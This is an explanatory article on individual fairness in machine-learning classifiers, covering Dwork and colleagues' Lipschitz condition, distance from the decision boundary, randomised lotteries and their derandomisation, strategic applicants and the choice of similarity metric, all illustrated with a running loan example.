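# Individual fairness and distance from a classifier's decision boundary: definitions, measurement and approximation

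## Classifiers, decision boundaries and individual fairness

Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Computer scientists apply it to software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, an interview or a university place. It compares one person with another, whereas group fairness, the more widely used alternative, compares averages between groups such as men and women.

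Individual fairness rests on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which is far older than computing and resolves little by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for courts in the United States. Journalists at ProPublica objected in 2016 that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores far more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders answered that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both sides wanted like cases treated alike but disagreed about which cases were alike.

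Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Most computer scientists formalize it by measuring how different two people are and how differently they are treated, then requiring that the difference in treatment not exceed the difference between the people. For yes-or-no decisions, this leads to the geometric question of how far a person is from the decision boundary, where the decision flips.

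### Scores, logits and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes what is known about a case and returns a guess at something unknown. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write the known features as X, the unknown target as Y and the classifier's guess as Ŷ = f(X). For a lender, X might be an applicant's income and savings, and Y might be whether the applicant will repay.

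Most classifiers compute a score, a single number that summarises the features, and compare it with a threshold. Body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is one such score. A rule that flags everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is a classifier, though a poor one. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both kinds are equally bad for a lender, the best rule is the one with the fewest errors, which accepts an applicant whenever the probability of repayment exceeds one half. A lender that loses more on a default than on turning away a good customer will set a higher threshold. A loss function expresses how bad each outcome is by assigning a number to each combination of case and decision.

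A neural network that sorts cases into two classes computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the logits z₀ and z₁ into probabilities:

p₁ = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀)))

The class probabilities depend only on the logit gap, z₁ − z₀. When the gap is zero, each class has probability one half. The class with the larger logit has the larger probability, so if a network picks the more likely class, the sign of the gap determines its decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes, where the top two scores tie.

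A small example will serve from here on. A bank computes the score

0.6·income + 0.8·savings − 5

with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars, and it accepts an applicant whose score is zero or above. One can read the score as a logit gap between "accept" and "reject". Ana has an income of 4 and savings of 3, which gives her 2.4 + 2.4 − 5 = −0.2, and the bank rejects her. Ben has the same income and savings of 3.5. His score is +0.2, and the bank accepts him. The decision boundary is the straight line on which 0.6·income + 0.8·savings equals 5, and it passes between them, at savings of 3.25 for anyone with their income. If the bank replaced its formula with a deep network that read several hundred features, the boundary would become a curved surface in a space of several hundred dimensions.

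The bank's rule is a hard classifier, which means it always gives the same input the same decision. A randomised classifier gives each input a probability of each decision, and the bank would then pick a decision at random according to those probabilities.

### Metrics and norms

Measuring how far apart Ana and Ben are requires a metric. A metric d assigns a non-negative distance to every pair of points. The distance from a point to itself is zero, and the distance between two points is the same in both directions. A metric also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

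Many metrics come from norms, which measure the length of a vector. The distance between two points is the length of the difference between them. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is straight-line length. The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences in each feature, and the L∞ norm takes only the largest of them. The choice of norm can change the distance a good deal. An applicant at (7, 7) differs from Ana by 3 in income and 4 in savings, so the distance between them is 5 in L2, 7 in L1 and 4 in L∞. Ana and Ben differ only in savings, so they are 0.5 apart in all three norms.

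Whether 0.5 is a small distance for a loan decision is not a mathematical question. A similarity metric is a function that measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and someone has to justify the choice of metric. The example simply assumes Euclidean distance.

### The condition of Dwork and colleagues

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011, presented at a conference in 2012). The paper was motivated by a Wall Street Journal report about an advertising network that tracked people's browsing, location and shopping and sorted them into 66 market segments. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers.

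Deleting race and sex from the data does not make a classifier fair, because other features carry the same information. *Classification* explains that a single visited website may correlate only faintly with a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains enough of these correlations to predict it well. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed giving the classifier explicit knowledge of who resembles whom, which is the awareness in their title, *Fairness Through Awareness*. They assumed a task-specific similarity metric, open to public discussion, that a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. They conceded that justifying such a metric was among the hardest parts of their framework.

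Their classifier M is randomised. It maps each individual x to a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. The fairness condition is that for every pair of individuals x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d is the similarity metric and D measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast an output may change as the input changes. In its general form the outputs may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs, and *Fairness Through Awareness* sets L to one.

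D is usually the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each outcome. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, and x is accepted with probability p and y with probability q, then the acceptance probabilities differ by |p − q| and so do the rejection probabilities, so the distance is |p − q|. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, state the condition for yes-or-no decisions in this form.

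Under the bank's hard rule, Ana's probability of acceptance is 0 and Ben's is 1, so their treatment differs by 1. Ana and Ben themselves differ by only 0.5, so the rule breaks the condition.

Ana, Ben and their decisions are enough to demonstrate the violation, whatever happens to everyone else. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, regard such compact proof as the mark of an individual notion of fairness. They also point out a gap, because the condition is symmetric and so does not identify Ana as the one with a grievance. The bank could satisfy it by raising her chances or lowering Ben's.

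Scaling up the metric does not make the rule fair. Doubling every distance would put Ana and Ben 1 apart and make that pair acceptable, but two applicants with the same income and savings of 3.2 and 3.3 would be only 0.2 apart and still fall on opposite sides of the line. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) observes that any finite dataset has an effective Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output difference to input difference among the people in it. With the original distances, Ana and Ben make that constant at least 2 and the closer pair makes it at least 10, while fairness allows at most 1. If applicants can fall anywhere in a connected region, a hard rule meets the condition only by giving everyone the same decision, as Ben-David and colleagues note.

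The bank can remove the jump by randomising its decisions. Suppose it treats its score as a logit gap and accepts each applicant with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Ana's chance is then about 45% and Ben's about 55%, a difference of 0.10, which is well within the permitted 0.5. Every other pair passes too, because the weights 0.6 and 0.8 form a vector of length one, so two scores differ by at most the Euclidean distance between the applicants, and the acceptance probability rises by at most 0.25 per unit of score.

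The condition equalises chances, so it does not guarantee that similar people receive the same decision. If the bank draws lots separately for Ana and Ben, there is still a 30% probability that Ben gets a loan and Ana does not, and a 20% probability of the reverse. Researchers still return to lotteries because thresholds fail so generally. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies applicants who alter their features to influence the decision. It proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed threshold violates individual fairness in this setting too, while a threshold drawn at random from a suitable distribution can satisfy it.

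Total variation never exceeds 1, so, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledged, the similarity metric needs a matching scale, with very similar people near 0 and very dissimilar people near 1. A pair more than 1 apart faces no constraint. They also offered an alternative D that compares ratios of probabilities, so that no outcome may be more than e^(d(x, y)) times as likely for one person as for the other. For Ana and Ben the permitted factor is e^0.5, about 1.65. The lottery above passes, with a ratio of about 1.22, while the hard rule fails at any distance, because no multiple of zero reaches one. With this D, the condition generalises differential privacy, a guarantee that the answer to a database query hardly depends on any one person's record. There, databases take the place of individuals, and the distance between two databases grows with the number of records in which they differ.

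### Choosing a fair classifier by linear programming

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given metric. One advertiser may want customers with good credit and another customers with poor credit, and both can respect the same judgement of who resembles whom. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues brought in the loss function L(x, a), the cost to the decision-maker of giving outcome a to person x. They then posed an optimisation problem:

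- minimise the expected loss, averaged over all individuals and over the random outcomes,
- subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair,
- with each M(x) a proper probability distribution.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, which here are the probabilities. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. For two outcomes, the constraint |p − q| ≤ d(x, y) splits into two linear inequalities, p − q ≤ d(x, y) and q − p ≤ d(x, y).

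Suppose a bank has only two applicants, Ana and Ben, and loses 1 whenever it accepts Ana or rejects Ben. Without the fairness condition, it would always reject Ana and accept Ben, at no loss. Under the condition, the metric allows their chances of acceptance to differ by at most 0.5, so the lowest average loss the bank can achieve is 0.25. It achieves this by giving Ana a chance of 0 and Ben 0.5, Ana 0.5 and Ben 1, or any pair in between with a gap of 0.5. The bank's losses determine whose chance changes. If the bank loses slightly more by accepting Ana than by rejecting Ben, the optimal chances are 0 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. If it loses more by rejecting Ben, they are 0.5 and 1.

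The program has practical limits. With 10,000 applicants, it has 10,000 unknowns and almost 100 million pairwise inequalities. It also assigns probabilities only to people in the dataset, but a lender needs a rule for new applicants too. Dwork and colleagues remarked that extending the solution to people outside the sample is a further problem.

A solution always exists, because a classifier that treats everybody identically satisfies the condition trivially. Fleisher, in *What's fair about individual fairness*, objects that a system that advises a college to deny every application treats similar people similarly, yet applicants who could have succeeded can still complain that it is unfair. The condition is thus at most one part of fairness. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, attributes this weakness to the condition's one-sided form, which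 limits how differently a classifier may treat people but never requires it to distinguish them. Eva considers the reverse inequality, D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y), just as well motivated in most cases. Requiring it as a general rule seems too strong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of airport screening, everyone's bag goes through the machine although passengers pose different risks, and many people see this uniform treatment as fair.

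The framework also assumes that a trusted data owner, such as the advertising network, runs the fair classifier. The vendor, such as the credit card company, supplies the loss function and sees only the resulting categories. If the vendor bases its decisions on the category alone, the combined procedure still satisfies the condition, whether or not those decisions are randomized.

That protection does not extend to several classifiers that compete for the same person. Dwork and Ilvento considered a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose a household-goods advertiser bids for one user with probability 0.8 and for another with probability 0.2, which its own metric permits. A job advertiser bids for each user with probability 0.5 but loses whenever both advertisers bid. The first user then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8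 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both advertisers are fair by their own metrics, yet the two users may be equally qualified for the job, and so at distance zero under the job advertiser's metric.

### Why equal acceptance rates are not enough

Statistical parity, a much simpler test of fairness, holds when the same share of people is accepted in each group. It needs no similarity metric. According to Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, group measures still dominate applied work largely because similarity metrics are difficult to specify.

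Dwork and colleagues rejected parity as a sufficient definition of fairness because a decision-maker can satisfy it and still treat individuals badly. In one of their examples, the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority the reverse is true. An employer who is unaware of this and recruits from finance in both groups hires at equal rates but selects the minority's less talented members. In another example, a firm deliberately hires unqualified members of the minority so that their poor results will justify excluding the group later. Parity also doesn't ensure that subsets of each group are treated alike. An advertiser can show an offer to both groups at equal rates, but choose minority members who are likely to want it and majority members who are not, and then use the clicks to learn who belongs to which group.

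*Classification* describes a company that selects people from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in the group it knows well and carelessly in the other. The second group then builds up a poor record, even if the company had no bad intent. The chapter compares this to the "glass cliff", in which struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives, and tend to replace them with white men when results disappoint.

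The Lipschitz condition rules out the deliberate version if the metric is sound. Under such a metric, unqualified people in the two groups are close together, so a firm that gives good chances to those in one group must give nearly the same chances to those in the other.

The individual fairness condition sometimes also produces parity between groups, depending on the earthmover distance between them. Each group is like a pile of earth of total weight one, spread over the space of individuals according to where its members are. The earthmover distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, where effort is weight multiplied by the distance carried. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with total variation distance and a metric that never exceeds 1, the largest gap in acceptance rates that a fair classifier can produce equals the earthmover distance.

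The first half of the proof uses the plan that moves the earth the smallest average distance, which matches members of one group with members of the other. Under a fair classifier, the chances of acceptance for two matched people differ by at most the distance between them, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance. The second half, that some fair classifier reaches this gap, follows from linear programming duality.

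Suppose two groups at the bank are identical except that each member of one has 0.1 less in savings than a counterpart in the other. The earthmover distance between the groups is then at most 0.1, and every classifier that meets the condition accepts the two groups at rates within ten percentage points of each other. The hard rule does not guarantee this. If everyone in the poorer group is at (4, 3.2) and everyone in the richer group is at (4, 3.3), it rejects the entire poorer group and accepts the entire richer group.

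When the groups lie far apart, the condition guarantees little. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives an example in which a minority S makes up a tenth of the population. The metric, which tracks something like credit scores, splits everyone into two tight clusters that are far from each other. In a population of 1,000, the low-credit cluster would hold 90 members of S and 90 others, and the high-credit cluster would hold 10 members of S and 810 others. A lender that offers good terms only to the high-credit cluster reaches 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority without breaking the condition. A hostile lender can also show the low-credit cluster an advertisement designed to drive people away, and so lose nearly all its minority customers while keeping most of the others.

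Adding parity to the condition does not work well here either. If all of S were in the low-credit cluster, equal rates would require the lender to treat that cluster like the majority, and the only classifiers left would treat almost everyone alike. Dwork and colleagues proposed relaxing the condition between the groups but keeping it within each. Their procedure first matches each member of S with a random mixture of majority members. This matching minimizes the total distance and gives similar members of S similar mixtures. The procedure then solves the linear program for the majority alone, with a loss function that also counts the matched members of S, and gives each member of S the treatment of their majority counterparts. The result, which they called fair affirmative action, has parity between the groups and individual fairness within each.

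Benítez-Peña and colleagues present the conflict as a formal incompatibility. If a model's predictions depend on group membership, any later correction that removes this dependence must give different outcomes to some people in different groups who had identical predictions. Under a metric that ignores group membership, two people at distance zero are then treated differently. *Fairness Through Awareness* also considers changing the metric, on the view that measured qualifications understate the potential of people who had less access to resources. The strongest members of S would then count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, and the dispute about parity would be about which metric to use.

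## How individual fairness becomes a matter of distance

Dwork and colleagues' condition for individual fairness compares the chances that a randomised classifier gives to two people, and does not involve decision boundaries. Almost every hard classifier fails this condition, so researchers who work with hard classifiers ask instead how much a person's features would have to change before the decision changed. The smallest such change, measured in a stated metric, is the person's boundary distance. The bank's weights form a vector of length one, so an applicant's Euclidean distance from the line is the absolute value of their score. Ana and Ben therefore both have a boundary distance of 0.2.

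Individual fairness is still connected to a person's distance from the decision boundary, because that distance limits how far a fair lottery can move the person's chance of acceptance from one half.

### Why hard classifiers fail the original condition

Suppose a hard classifier accepts x and rejects y. Their treatment differs by 1, so a Lipschitz condition with constant L requires 1 ≤ L·d(x, y). Two people who receive different decisions must therefore be at least 1/L apart.

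Suppose the set of possible applicants is connected, meaning that it has no gaps. Then you can get from any applicant to any other through a chain of possible applicants, each less than 1/L from the one before. The decision cannot change from one applicant in the chain to the next, so everyone gets the same decision. This is why Ben-David and colleagues remark that only constant rules pass on such a set. With L = 1, for example, an applicant with an income and savings of 10 each is about 9.2 from Ana. Ten equal steps of 0.92 connect them, so a bank that rejects Ana would have to reject this applicant too.

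A larger L only makes the steps shorter. A hard rule that accepts some people and rejects others can satisfy the fairness condition only if there is a gap in the population between the two groups. If all applicants fell into two clusters at least 1/L apart, the bank could accept one cluster and reject the other, but incomes and savings rarely form such separate clusters.

### Comparing a person with everyone nearby

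Under the usual relaxation, two people count as similar if the distance between them is at most ε, the similarity radius. A decision about x is fair if everyone within ε of x receives the same decision. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for neural networks and calls the largest ε for which a person's decision is fair that person's local individual fairness parameter. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) applies it to decision trees and reports the share of people in a test set whose decisions meet it. The 2012 paper uses the Lipschitz condition, which has no radius, although Ben-David and colleagues attribute the radius-based definition to it.

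A person x fails this test if their distance from the decision boundary is less than ε, and passes if it is more. If someone within ε of x receives a different decision, the decision changes at some point on the straight line between them. That point is on the boundary and is no farther from x than the other person is. Conversely, if the boundary is closer than ε, there are people with the other decision arbitrarily close to the nearest boundary point, so some of them are within ε of x. If the distance is exactly ε, the result depends on which decision applies on the boundary itself. The bank accepts a score of exactly zero, so at ε = 0.2 Ben passes and Ana fails.

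The relaxed test and the original condition can disagree. At ε = 0.1 both Ana and Ben pass, although their decisions violate the Lipschitz condition. At ε = 0.3 both fail because some possible applicants within 0.3 of each would get the opposite decision. Ana and Ben are 0.5 apart, so the test doesn't compare them with each other. The results therefore depend heavily on ε. As Ranzato and colleagues observe, anyone who passes under one notion of similarity also passes under a narrower one, so shrinking the radius can improve a classifier's results but never worsen them.

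### What a fair lottery guarantees about distance

Let p(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier accepts x, and suppose that it satisfies the original condition, |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y). The bank can turn this lottery into a hard rule by accepting everyone whose p is at least 1/2. The hard rule will usually break the condition, but its boundary distances obey

boundary distance of x ≥ |p(x) − 1/2|

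To see why, take any person z who receives the opposite decision from x. The values p(x) and p(z) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so they differ by at least |p(x) − 1/2|. Fairness means that they differ by at most d(x, z). Every such z is therefore at least |p(x) − 1/2| from x, and so is the decision boundary.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of neural networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, gives the same inequality for any 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on the boundary. The score underestimates the distance wherever it grows more slowly than the distance does. For example, the logistic lottery from the previous section gives Ana a chance of about 0.45, which guarantees a distance of only 0.05, when the true distance is 0.2. Her chance never rises by more than 0.25 per unit of distance, so dividing the bound by 0.25 recovers almost the full 0.2. This correction helps less farther from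 the boundary. An applicant with a score of 4 has a chance of 0.982, which guarantees a distance of 1.93 after the correction, less than half the true distance. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) describes a similar shortfall in smoothed classifiers, whose p averages the decisions on many altered copies of an input. Even when the limit on how fast p can change is the best possible, the resulting bound on distance may not be the best possible.

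The converse of the inequality fails, because a chance close to one half does not mean that the boundary is near. For example, a lottery that gives everyone a chance of 0.51 satisfies the condition, but the hard rule made from it accepts everyone, so it has no boundary.

A large boundary distance also doesn't mean that the lottery is fair. Suppose the bank gives applicants a chance of 0.45 if their score is below 0, 0.55 if it is between 0 and 3, and 0.95 if it is above 3. Two applicants with scores of 2.95 and 3.05 are 0.1 apart, but their chances differ by 0.4, four times what the condition allows, even though both are about 3 away from the boundary. Boundary distance depends only on where p crosses one half, so jumps elsewhere don't affect it.

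### From signed distance back to a fair lottery

Signed distance is boundary distance with a plus sign for people the classifier accepts and a minus sign for people it rejects. Ana's is −0.2 and Ben's is +0.2. Signed distance is 1-Lipschitz in the metric used to measure it, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a proof with two cases.

If x and y receive the same decision, anyone treated differently from y is also treated differently from x. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to the nearest such person is therefore at most d(x, y) plus the distance from y to the nearest such person. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most d(x, y).

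If x and y receive different decisions, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a. The boundary distance of x is at most d(x, a) and y's is at most d(a, y), so their sum is at most d(x, y). The signed distances of x and y have opposite signs, so the difference between them equals this sum. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) relies on the same crossing point. For Ana and Ben, the sum is 0.4, and they are 0.5 apart.

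The bank can therefore accept each applicant with probability

p(x) = 1/2 + signed distance of x

replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. This clipping never widens the difference between two people, so the lottery satisfies the condition of Dwork and colleagues with total variation distance. Ana's chance is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.7. Applicants at least 0.5 from the line get a certain decision.

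If a fair lottery gives a chance of at least one half to the people the bank's rule accepts and less than one half to the others, the earlier inequality means that each person's chance can differ from one half by at most their boundary distance. The signed-distance lottery meets this limit exactly, unless the chance first reaches 0 or 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) makes the matching point about scores: any two-class classifier has a signed distance function, and its absolute value is the true distance to the boundary rather than an underestimate.

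Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, had already studied similar lotteries. Their linear predictors accept x with probability (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2, where ⟨w, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the features and both w and x have length at most one. This probability changes in proportion to x's distance from a plane, by at most 1/2 per unit of distance. They consider this too gradual for an employer who wants only candidates above some level of quality, so they also study steeper, logistic predictors.

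*The Price of Robustness* states the result for any bounded set in which a path joins any two points, but the second case of the proof tacitly requires the straight line between x and y to stay inside the set. Suppose the set of possible people is shaped like a horseshoe, with the decision changing at the bend and the two tips 0.1 apart. If distance means the distance to the nearest person treated differently, the tips have signed distances of +0.1 and −0.1. These differ by 0.2, twice what the Lipschitz condition allows.

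Halving the slope fixes this. If two people get different decisions, each is at most d(x, y) from someone treated differently, because they have each other, so their signed distances differ by at most 2·d(x, y). Accepting with probability 1/2 plus half the signed distance is therefore fair on any set, including a finite list of actual applicants. If Ana and Ben are the only applicants, each is 0.5 from the nearest differently treated person, and their chances become 0.25 and 0.75. These chances are among the optimal solutions to the two-person linear program in the previous section.

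### Somebody is always near the boundary

Boundary distance cannot serve as a fairness requirement for every possible person. If applicants can fall anywhere in a connected region, any hard classifier that accepts some and rejects others has a boundary inside that region. However small the test's radius, people close enough to that boundary fail. Requiring everyone to pass would again leave only constant classifiers. We can still use the test to identify and count the people who fail.

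One reply is to count only real people. Dwork and colleagues noted that their condition applies to real individuals, who may be far fewer than the possible encodings. A boundary through a region that contains no real individuals therefore does not separate any real people.

Ranzato and colleagues show that a fairness check can give a wrong result if it includes inputs that couldn't describe a real person. In their example, two decision trees vote on a person's label. The data has two numbers for colour, one for white and one for black, and exactly one of them should be 1. Both trees give white people the same label, but they disagree when both numbers are 0. A program that checks this impossible case therefore reports that the model is unfair to white people. They exclude such cases by requiring exactly one of the numbers to be 1. They still compare each person with every possible person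 nearby, whereas some earlier work on fair trees used only the nearest people in a dataset.

Ben-David and colleagues warn that comparing someone with hypothetical people may be overly conservative, although passing this test is a stronger guarantee, because someone who is not mistreated relative to any possible person cannot be mistreated relative to anyone in an actual population. If the comparison includes only real applicants, the verdict depends on who applies. For example, if Ana is the only applicant, the test cannot detect unequal treatment because there is nobody to compare her with.

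A classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair in its training data and still discriminate against a small group missing from that data. Rothblum and Yona require the condition to hold, with a little slack, for all but a small share α of random pairs from the population. They prove that this property carries over from a large enough sample to the population, provided the class of predictors is not too complex. The relaxed condition protects groups that are large compared with α, but not individuals. In a population of 10,000, one person belongs to about 0.02% of pairs, so with α at 1%, a classifier could treat that person unfairly in every comparison and still meet the condition.

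Another reply is to vary only the sensitive features, such as race or sex. Yadav and colleagues give these features a weight of zero in the metric, so two people who differ only in them are at distance zero. At ε = 0, the test checks whether changing only the sensitive features would change the decision. The bank's rule passes for everyone because it uses only income and savings. This answers the objection, but the protection is narrow because other features may carry the same information as the sensitive ones. At any ε above zero, the boundary in income and savings matters again and the objection still applies.

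To compute the distance under such a metric, Yadav and colleagues set the sensitive features to each possible value in turn, measure the distance in the other features, and take the smallest result. This minimum is correct only if the person's decision is the same for every value of the sensitive features, which one must check separately. Suppose the bank added 0.3 to the score of everyone in one group. Ana, who is outside the group, would still score −0.2, and an otherwise identical member would score +0.1. The distances are 0.2 and 0.1, so the minimum is 0.1. But the bank accepts the identical member, who is at distance zero from Ana, so the decision is unfair to Ana even at ε = 0.

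### Evidence and the direction of harm

Ben-David and colleagues require any notion of fairness to rest on comparisons, so a population in which everyone has identical features and receives the same decision can never count as unfair. Under the Lipschitz condition, two people such as Ana and Ben are enough to prove a violation. Ben-David and colleagues generalise this by requiring a notion of individual fairness to have a fixed number k such that at most k people and their decisions can prove any violation. Statistical parity has no such number, because adding or removing one person can change whether a population satisfies it.

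Boundary distance only partly meets the requirement of finite evidence. A person who received a loan and is within ε of Ana is evidence against the bank. A boundary distance of 0.2 shows only that such a person could exist, and anyone complaining on Ana's behalf still has to find one.

Ben-David and colleagues also require a way to identify who is mistreated. Neither the Lipschitz condition nor boundary distance alone provides one. The distance is the same for Ana and Ben, but adding the sign identifies Ana as the one with a possible complaint, assuming everyone prefers to get the loan.

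Ben-David and colleagues also propose a notion that a hard classifier can satisfy without treating everyone alike. It requires the accepted region to be convex, so anyone who lies between accepted people must also be accepted. They think this makes sense when every feature counts consistently for or against a person. With n features, any violation can be shown with at most n + 2 people. If the features are income and savings, a rejected applicant inside a triangle formed by three accepted ones is enough. The bank's straight-line rule satisfies this notion, so Ana has no complaint under it, even though Ben gets a loan with only 0.5 more in savings.

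They also suggest several ways to score unfairness. One is the probability that a randomly drawn person provides evidence that x is mistreated. Unlike boundary distance, this score depends on how many real people x can be compared with, and a person in a sparsely populated region may have few even when very close to the boundary.

Different scores can lead to different remedies. Suppose ten applicants are similar, and a bank accepts one and rejects nine. Nine of the ten are mistreated, but the bank can make the group's treatment equal by changing one decision and rejecting the accepted applicant, which harms that applicant and helps nobody. If the bank did this by moving the boundary well past the whole group, all ten boundary distances could increase, so longer distances don't prove that anyone is better off.

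### Turning a fair lottery into a hard rule

The remaining reply to the objection is to randomise decisions. But Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) note in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that the same person may then get different decisions on different attempts, and that someone who can try repeatedly will eventually get a wrong one. They propose randomising once, by drawing a hard classifier at random from a family and using it for everyone.

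The simplest version draws one threshold r between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose p is at least r. With the signed-distance lottery, the bank accepts both Ana and Ben if r is at most 0.3, only Ben if r is between 0.3 and 0.7, and neither if r is above 0.7. They therefore receive different decisions 40% of the time, the difference between their chances. Separate lotteries would give them different decisions 58% of the time, and in 9% of cases Ana would get the loan and Ben would not. The draw moves the bank's line to a random position within 0.5 of its original place. Some applicants are still near the line after each draw, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

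Wu and colleagues prove that one shared threshold preserves fairness perfectly in expectation. But every decision then depends on a single random draw, so if most applicants have a p close to one half, the bank will accept nearly all of them or nearly none. An earlier method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan avoids this by sorting people into buckets and giving each bucket its own pseudo-random threshold. This keeps the number of acceptances close to what the lottery would produce, but two similar people in different buckets may face unrelated thresholds. Wu and colleagues show that this can be almost as unfair as making a separate random draw for each person.

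Their compromise uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts people into buckets so that the probability of separating two people equals the distance between them. If the bank had such a scheme for its metric, Ana and Ben would share a bucket half the time. They would receive different decisions with probability 0.4 when they shared a bucket and about 0.58 when they did not, which averages to 0.49.

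The guarantee for a single draw is weaker. In one example from the paper, with probability at least 3/4, at most 24% of pairs within 0.05 of each other receive different decisions. An ordinary fixed line may split far fewer. If applicants' scores were spread evenly over a range of 10, it would split roughly 0.5% of such pairs at most. But it would always split people at the same place, whereas randomising spreads the risk.

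Some unfairness remains whenever the family is finite. If the possible people form a convex set and at least one classifier in the family treats some of them differently, there are pairs of people, arbitrarily close together, whom a randomly chosen classifier treats differently with probability at least 1 divided by the size of the family. That probability is at least 1% for a bank that picks one of 100 lines, and 100% for a single hard classifier, which is a family of one.

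Fixing the number of places can also make a lottery more sensitive to small changes in the reviews. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) studies a rule much like the signed-distance lottery. Each candidate's chance rises linearly with a score based on reviews and is then clipped. The chances must add up to the number of places, so the rule raises or lowers all of them by a common amount before clipping. A small change in the reviews can alter this amount and so affect many candidates. In the worst case this doubles the total change in their chances, so the rule halves the slope to compensate. Within a single round, however, the adjustment is the same for everyone, so it does not add to the difference between two candidates.

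### When applicants respond to the rule

The argument so far treats people's features as fixed. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, applicants know the threshold and can raise their score to reach it, at a cost that grows with the size of the increase. They do so only if acceptance is worth the cost. Suppose the bank's loan is worth an increase of up to 0.3. Ana, at −0.2, raises her score to 0 and gets the loan. An applicant at −0.31 does not try, and the bank rejects them. The effective boundary has moved from 0 to −0.3, and Ana's signed distance from it is +0.1 instead of −0.2.

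A fixed threshold is still unfair, but now at the new boundary of −0.3, where applicants just above get a loan and those just below do not. Their costs also differ sharply, because those just above pay almost as much as the loan is worth to them and those just below pay nothing. The paper proves that both differences violate the Lipschitz condition for any constant, if the score always changes at some minimum rate as the features change.

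A random threshold removes both jumps if its distribution is spread out enough. Decisions satisfy the condition with constant M if the threshold's probability density never exceeds M divided by the steepest slope of the score. For the bank, M and the steepest slope are both 1, so it is enough to spread the threshold evenly over an interval of length 1, the same spread as in the signed-distance lottery. A similar limit on the density makes costs fair. The paper uses linear programming to find the most accurate distribution within the limit.

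Randomising reduced accuracy much more on one dataset than on the other. The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and unfairness by the largest ratio of outcome difference to distance between any two people. On 5,000 simulated applicants based on FICO credit scores, randomising reduced the ratio from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the records of 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, the ratio fell from 3.16 to 0.56 and the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587. In theory, the ratio for a fixed threshold has no upper limit, so its measured value depends on how close together the sampled people happen to be. The guarantees also assume that the cost of improving depends only on the change in score, so they may fail if two applicants with the same score face different costs for the same improvement.

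## Choosing the similarity metric

A boundary distance depends on the metric as well as the classifier, so it cannot be used to assess fairness until someone has justified the metric. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10, both in thousands of dollars. P has an income of 42 and a debt of 5. P is 2 from the income limit and 5 from the debt limit, so P's boundary distance is 2. Q has an income of 60 and a debt of 7. Q's nearest limit is the debt limit, which is 3 away, so P is closer to rejection than Q.

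Now suppose a unit of debt counts half as much as a unit of income. Q is then 1.5 from the boundary and P is still 2, so the order reverses. At a similarity radius of 1.8, both pass under the first metric but Q fails under the second, although the applicants and the lender's rule are the same. Q is closer than P whenever a unit of debt counts for less than two-thirds of a unit of income.

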